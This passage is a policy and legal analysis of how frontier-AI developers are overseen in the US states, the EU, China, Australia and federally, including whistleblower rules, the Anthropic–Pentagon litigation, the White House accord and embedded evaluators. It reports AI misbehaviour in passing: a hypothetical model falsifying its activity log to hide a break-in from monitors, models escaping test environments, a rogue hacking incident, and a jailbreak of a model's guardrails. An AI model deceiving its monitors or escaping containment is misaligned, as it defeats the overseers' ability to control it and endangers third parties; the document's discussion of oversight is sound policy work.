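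Larkfield probably doesn't have to send an incident report to any of the three states. The model injured nobody, the damage is far below $1 billion, and so far there is no sign that the model deceived its developer. The states might learn of the break-in only from the next quarterly summary on internal use, and only if Larkfield considers it relevant to catastrophic risk.

Suppose that on the same morning the team also finds that the model falsified its activity log to hide the break-in from Larkfield's monitors. This might well be a critical safety incident if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Larkfield is the first to judge this, and it has an interest in deciding that the risk is no higher. If it accepts that the incident qualifies, it must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March.

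If Larkfield stays silent and has also broken its own framework, it could owe about $7 million, which it earns in about three hours. The total consists of $2 million in California, $1 million in Illinois (where the framework duty has not yet taken effect), and $4 million in New York if a court treats the breach of the framework as a second violation. None of the three laws lets an official order Larkfield to switch off the model, so an attorney general who wanted that would have to ask a court under some other law.

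In the EU, Larkfield would have until 6 March under the code to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Commission could then demand documents and evaluate the model. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. If the model is a modified version of one Larkfield sells in Europe, the Commission has a good argument that its powers apply, and it could restrict the version on sale. If Larkfield built the model from scratch and never intends to sell it, the Act may not apply at all, and the Commission would have no model on the market to withdraw.

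The EU's advantage is therefore greatest for models on sale and smallest for experimental models like the one most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The state laws explicitly cover internal use, but their regulators can do little about it except read summaries and seek fines. The agents in the attack also used GPT-5.6, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), which might have given the Commission grounds to act, but the attack took place three weeks before the Commission's powers began.

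### Protection for employees who report a danger

Developers decide which incidents to report, so regulators depend heavily on employees who disagree with those decisions. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence a "covered employee", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

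If a company dismisses an employee who made a report and she sues, she only has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and if she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

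Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for any director or officer accused in the report. At OpenAI, the reports should also reach the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, because the chair receives what the company's directors regularly receive. A director who has read such a report would find it harder to claim in a *Caremark* suit that she did not know about the problem.

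A quarterly report can still reach the directors too late. The Hugging Face attack began two months after the first known warning sign, so the directors might not have received an employee's report until after the attack had begun. An employee with an urgent concern would do better to go straight to the attorney general.

Illinois has similar protections, and covered employees there can also report to the emergency agency, but its law lacks California's special rules on proof and lawyers' fees. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report violations of law or serious dangers to public safety. California's and Illinois's general whistleblower laws also help staff who are not covered employees. Connecticut's law is narrower and concentrates on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at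 Baker McKenzie.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, covering contractors and job applicants as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of AI Act violations. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report. But it mainly helps people who work in Europe, and most of the staff who would see a dangerous test at OpenAI or Anthropic work in California.

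### Enforcement so far

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

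According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The company said its tests and experts had found no such ability in this model. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

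SB 53 would excuse any false statement OpenAI made about complying with its framework if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the law has no such exception for breaking the framework itself. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, so a company that wants to avoid this has a reason to make vaguer or fewer promises.

California Attorney General Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the release, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is the most serious action any state has taken over the testing of a frontier model, but the title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the case, because the unfair competition law Bonta relies on also forbids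 business practices that violate other statutes.

The choice of laws makes sense. The attack killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI could argue that it was not a critical safety incident. Bonta could also get only a fine under SB 53, while Engadget reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments. The Commission could issue that sort of order itself for a model on the EU market, without asking a judge.

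By early December, the Commission had held its powers for only four months, and no fine or market restriction on a general-purpose model had become public. The Commission would normally begin with requests for information, which can stay confidential. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws before January.

### China's approval before launch

Developers can release a model in the United States and the EU without prior government approval, but a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China usually needs the government's acceptance first. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, the provider of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The second step is formally a filing, but in practice officials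 test the service and can keep it off the market until they are satisfied.

Officials can also order a provider to correct a fault or suspend the service. This gives China's regulator more power over a launch than the Commission has, but the review is largely about content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breach of copyright, and sets a minimum of 2,000 questions for testing models. A model might pass by refusing to discuss politics, even if it is good at breaking into computers.

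The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. If Larkfield were Chinese, its internal model would not have needed approval under these rules, although China's cybersecurity laws would apply to the break-in. The Chinese and European rules have the same weakness, because both apply mainly to products that reach the public.

### Australia without a statute

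Australia has no frontier-AI statute and must rely on more general powers. Its parliament held a hearing on the breach of the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company.

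A committee can summon anyone in Australia, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to summon people. But a committee can do little about an executive who stays in San Francisco and declines to appear. It also cannot order a developer to publish a framework, report the next incident or withdraw a model. The privacy regulator can investigate how an organisation protected people's records, and the police can investigate a crime, but neither has a routine right to see a developer's safety tests before something goes wrong.

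A hearing can still embarrass a company into answering, and a large developer that wants government contracts has good reason to cooperate. But if its answers are vague, the committee has no earlier filings to compare them with. Under SB 53, the authorities would at least have the published framework and the quarterly summaries.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

The American state laws may not last in their present form, because Congress can pre-empt them by passing a federal statute that displaces them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to take AI regulation away from the states, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted. The order could direct federal agencies to oppose state laws, but a president cannot repeal them.

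The most detailed proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years it would pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, ArcaMax reports. In return, it would impose federal disclosure and incident-reporting duties much like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It would also give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, and put the center in charge of the new rules.

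OpenAI made a similar proposal in June 2026 under the name "reverse federalism". Congress would write the main state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Developers would keep roughly their current duties but answer only to the federal government.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a model is the same in every state, so one set of rules should govern it. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* says the country needs clear and consistent national standards to develop AI safely and keep its lead. The Trump administration worries that overregulation will slow development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A more practical argument is that federal agencies can see classified intelligence about threats, while a state's emergency office mostly sees what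 companies send it.

The states reply that Congress has not passed anything to replace their laws. When he signed SB 315, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. Several enforcers are also harder to capture or distract than one, since three attorneys general could still sue a developer if a federal agency lost interest in it.

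The complaint about a patchwork of conflicting rules is fairly weak for these laws, because their definitions match and the revenue threshold spares start-ups most of the work. SB 53 has not obviously driven investors away either. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total. Half of that was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already there, so the figure does not show that a stricter law would be harmless. The complaint will become stronger if more states pass laws and those laws begin to differ. CSIS reports that bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

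The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft closely follows the state laws, so the public might lose little if Congress passed all of it and the federal duties started on the day the state ones ended. If Congress passed only the pre-emption, large developers could go back to treating their frameworks as voluntary. Bonta's lawsuit would probably survive either version, because it relies on laws that apply to every business, not just AI developers. The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states have brought cases against OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, and most of those would probably survive too.

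The state laws already allow a compromise in which federal rules replace some or all of their requirements. Officials in California and New York may accept an incident report filed under an equivalent federal rule instead of one filed under state law, though New York would still receive a copy. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole law if those rules also required independent audits.

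SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, an exception that needs no action by Congress. An agency could therefore try to release a developer from the duty to report an incident to California by putting a confidentiality clause in their contract.

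## Federal powers the US government has used on AI developers

Congress has not passed a frontier-AI law like California's or New York's, but in 2026 federal officials interfered with developers more forcefully than any state did. They used laws on exports, military purchasing and consumer protection, and asked for cooperation where no law applied. How well a developer can resist depends heavily on which law the officials use.

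| Power | Statute | What triggers it | What the government can do | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A national security or foreign policy concern | Require a licence before foreigners receive a product or technology | Apply for a licence or appeal within the Commerce Department; sue on narrow grounds |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act, Title I | A need the president considers necessary for national defence | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | Reject the order on limited grounds; ask Commerce for relief; sue |
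| Information demands | Defense Production Act, Title VII | A need for facts to administer the Act or study an industry | Require reports, records and testimony | Refuse, then argue the point when the government asks a court to enforce the demand |
| Supply-chain exclusion | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system | Exclude a supplier from those systems | Sue in a federal district court |
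| Supply-chain exclusion | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | A risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product | Exclude a supplier from an agency's purchases | Petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days |
| Consumer protection | FTC Act, section 5 | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Demand documents; order the practice to stop | Ask the commission to narrow a demand; appeal a final order |

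### The June export order

Under the Commerce Department's long-standing export controls, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A laboratory may therefore need a licence to show a design to one of its own foreign engineers.

On 12 June 2026 the department applied export controls to two newly launched Anthropic models. Mythos 5 is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is a version with extra guardrails for the public. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

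Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the order required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. A company that sells through a website can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals, and a wilful breach of export law carries up to 20 years in prison.

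In late June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the restriction on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

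The words "future models" may matter more than the suspension, because an order about two products ended with an understanding about all their successors. The published passages of the letter don't cover what happens if officials object to a release and Anthropic disagrees.

Anthropic could have sued, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge an agency for acting arbitrarily. A company can still argue that an order exceeds the export statute or violates the Constitution. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, persuaded a federal appeals panel that export controls on his encryption code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. A developer could make the same argument, but it is harder to argue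 that the billions of numbers inside a model are somebody's speech. Negotiation also restored Anthropic's products in 18 days, faster than most lawsuits.

### Requests and voluntary tests

In June the White House requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. No statute required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen a rival lose two products. OpenAI agreed, while saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman said he disliked the government picking customers.

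The same month, President Trump ordered the government to create a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot by itself impose a duty on a private company. A developer can decline the tests, so it has nothing to challenge in court.

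The tests can help both sides. Government experts may know from classified intelligence which kinds of attack to look for, and a developer would rather learn of a flaw before release than receive an export order three days later. But if officials sent such an order to a company that had declined testing, every other developer would treat the tests as compulsory.

### The Defense Production Act

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, the president can require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them before others. This does not change who owns the company. For example, if the army needed a developer's computing capacity for a month and the developer had already promised it to a bank, a priority order would put the army first, and the Act would protect the developer if the bank sued over the delay.

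Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The three state laws later adopted the same threshold. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a president could reinstate the requirement without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

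In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without usage restrictions. He did not carry out the threat, and it is uncertain whether he would have succeeded. Commerce's regulations allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not sell what was ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were regular terms and that an unrestricted Claude was not a product it sold. The government could have answered that it already used Claude and only wanted fewer conditions. The fine for wilfully disobeying an order is at most $10,000, which is trivial for Anthropic, but an executive could also go to prison for up to a year.

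### Is a broken safety promise deceptive?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the FTC began applying it to internet companies in the mid-1990s because Congress had passed no general privacy law. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites reports that the OpenAI investigation concerns the loss of control that led to the Hugging Face attack.

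Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. It has long brought cases over broken privacy promises on this basis, so a broken safety promise can be deceptive too.

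Much would depend on the wording. A developer that writes "we run every dangerous test on an isolated network" takes a serious risk if that is untrue. "We aim to isolate our tests" is much safer, because a failed attempt does not make the statement false. A developer could also argue that nobody subscribes to a chatbot because of a technical document about unreleased models. This argument is weaker when the customer is a bank or hospital that asked about safety before signing a contract.

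The FTC can demand documents and sworn answers, but it must ask a court to enforce a demand that a company refuses. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, settled a case over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement.

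The FTC can also use Section 5 for purposes that have little to do with safety. According to the Cato Institute, the FTC intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their products deceptive.

### What Anthropic and the Department of War demanded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits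 were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

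At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even over work unrelated to defence. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under both supply-chain statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

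### Two courts, two answers

Lin blocked the measures in late March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that Section 3252 concerns hostile saboteurs and that the evidence did not show Anthropic was one. She also found that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

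The sequence of events badly hurt the government's case. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation on 2 March, after Hegseth had already announced it. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". In court, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation and argued instead that the company might sabotage a later update.

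Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no power to issue his directive. The ruling also does not require the department to buy Claude, since Lin left it free to end its contracts lawfully. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*) and had already appealed the March order (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

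The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled 2 to 1 for the government on 25 September. Section 4713 also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the majority applied this phrase to Anthropic's practice of training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

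Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. Under the majority's interpretation, according to the National Law Review, a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

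The rulings are compatible on the statutes, since only section 3252 requires hostile intent, but they are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin thought the department's continued interest in a contract undermined its claim to fear sabotage. The majority noted that the department had kept pursuing business with Anthropic after the company published articles calling for limits on AI, and concluded that the department objected to the refused contract term, not to Anthropic's opinions.

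For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude, and contractors may still use it for unrelated work. Some contractors may drop it anyway, because it is unclear whether the ban covers products such as accounting software that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a defence contract.

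On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

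### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours of the action against Anthropic, as Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. In January Hegseth had ordered that every department contract to buy AI must permit "any lawful use", so OpenAI presumably accepted the term that Anthropic rejected. Altman said the agreement also reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. The two sides reportedly also agreed on a technical "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

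Anthropic wanted the customer to promise not to do two things, even if they were legal. OpenAI seems to have relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards. Safeguards may work even if the customer breaks its promises, but they are also closer to what the D.C. Circuit called manipulation. If OpenAI's safety layer blocks a task that the department considers lawful and necessary, the department could use section 4713 against OpenAI too.

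### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government argues that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and that a supplier that adds its own is making public policy without answering to voters, who elected the president but not Amodei. It also argues that a supplier's limits could endanger soldiers, because an officer under attack can hardly wait for a company to approve an exception. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

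Anthropic accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but claimed the right to say what its product could safely do and to refuse to sell it for other purposes. Similarly, a helicopter manufacturer can warn against flying above a certain altitude without commanding the air force. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's main concern was reliability, than for surveillance, which a model might do very well. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was largely that the law permits too much.

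One weakness in the government's position on surveillance is that officials often decide in secret what the law allows them to collect, and the people they watch may never be able to challenge that decision in court. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a better law, but it may be the only objection anyone raises before the surveillance begins.

Both sides agreed that the department could buy from someone else, which would have ended most of the dispute. The argument that elected officials should decide how the army uses AI does not justify stopping an army contractor from using Claude to write its advertisements.

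### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The force is meant to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027. It is separate from the Justice Department's task force.

The Force has no known power to give developers orders. Its four leaders have more power in their own jobs, according to Crowell & Moring. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, Jay Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence, Michael holds a senior post at the Department of War, and Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office. None of them runs the Commerce Department, so the Force would have to persuade Commerce or the president to impose another export control.

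A request from the Force could still be hard to refuse. The Cato Institute reports that Michael, its vice chair, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Developers have reason to take his warning seriously, because he negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo that justified excluding it.

### Pressure without published reasons

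The Cato Institute objects that the executive can take a model off the market without meeting a published standard or explaining itself, and that companies cannot appeal. Officials can therefore use a voluntary agreement as a threat, and a future president could punish a company for its chatbot's political statements on the pretext of safety. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this kind of executive control "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules.

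The claim about appeals is too broad, because Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts and won in one of them. Cato's criticism applies better to export controls, where the usual ground of challenge is unavailable. It applies best to requests, because a company that has agreed to a request has no order for a judge to strike down.

Defenders of the executive branch can reply that no other federal law offered an obvious way to withdraw the model within days. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, criminals could have used Fable to break into computers for months while Congress debated a bill.

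This justifies acting before explaining, but not withholding the explanation once the danger has passed. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak was unusual. By 30 June the department could have published at least a summary of its evidence, without instructions for repeating the attack, so outsiders could judge whether the shutdown had been necessary.

### What new federal laws would change

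According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and would also cover developers' internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill, which leaked. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, it would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let developers pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics doubt that the government would ever meet the draft's threshold for blocking a dangerous model. The draft went beyond what Anthropic had publicly advocated, and the company has promised to rewrite parts of it.

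The White House has shown less urgency about legislation. Its September accord with developers says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". An executive order signed the same day asked officials to draft legislation within 60 days, but only to define "super intelligence".

A new power to stop models might not restrain the executive. The Fable jailbreak might not have counted as an imminent catastrophic risk. If so, the Secretary of Commerce could not have used the FRONTIER Act's suspension power, but he could still have used export controls, which have a looser standard and less court review. To prevent this, Congress would have to say that the new procedure replaces the export-control procedure for AI models, or require the same published reasons and court review whichever law officials use.

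## Auditors, embedded evaluators and industry bodies

By September 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. That month the White House asked the largest developers to let private auditors check their safeguards. A good auditor can see evidence that officials usually cannot, such as training records and ignored alarms. But private overseers have only the powers that a contract or statute gives them. Their value depends on who appoints and pays them, what they can see, who receives their findings, and whether they can stop anything.

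### What the White House accord contains

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its single page of text describes four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
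2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose the monitors at Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, miss one escape in three. The internal team overlooks the fault because it helped design the monitors. An outside auditor finds it and tells the board committee, which can order a repair. Only the committee has authority over the staff. That authority comes from company law, so a board could set up such a committee without any accord.

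According to The National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications or testing methods for auditors, does not require anyone to publish the auditors' reports, and names no federal agency to supervise it. It also has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### "Believe" and "should"

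A former official of CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticised the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. When CFIUS allows a deal on conditions, the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord reads "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The former official writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove a breach. The accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

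The closing lines are slightly stronger than this criticism suggests. The signatories say their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. But they do not define what would count as doing it. Larkfield could hire an auditor for one week, show it two old models and shelve the report. Outsiders could not verify how thorough the audit was, no agency would monitor it, and no court could order a better one.

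The accord could still serve as a draft for a law, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step".

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the best-documented steps since. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, which it said supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Both developers already had a board safety committee; OpenAI's is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In December the White House was still asking for auditors by the end of the month, which suggests that some signatories had not yet hired one.

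### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and studies models that are still in training. Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing that late could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. But OpenAI's own timeline supports the conclusion, because the first warnings came during training.

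Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to bring in evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The four organisations that OpenAI chose have narrower jobs:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a second METR assessment will test the company's monitors.
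- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four credible but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships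 over time.

Apollo's terms restrict its conversations with OpenAI staff and what it can publish from them. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. If OpenAI has not approved her as a contact, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. Even if she is approved, Apollo can publish what she says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

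OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This right is valuable because it lets the public know that something is missing. If a developer controlled the whole text, it could make a partial check look complete.

Talking to evaluators may be risky for staff. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. California's SB 53 might not protect an employee in this position, because an embedded evaluator is neither a public authority nor a colleague.

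### Who controls the report

According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish, weeks after promising them editorial independence. Both companies dispute at least part of this account. Anthropic says the evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty could need the company's permission to publish criticism of it.

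Developers have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could reveal this to a competitor, even by accident. But evaluators may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is, for example if the training method taught it to cheat. A neutral third party could settle disputes over access to this information, but at present the developer and the evaluator must negotiate them.

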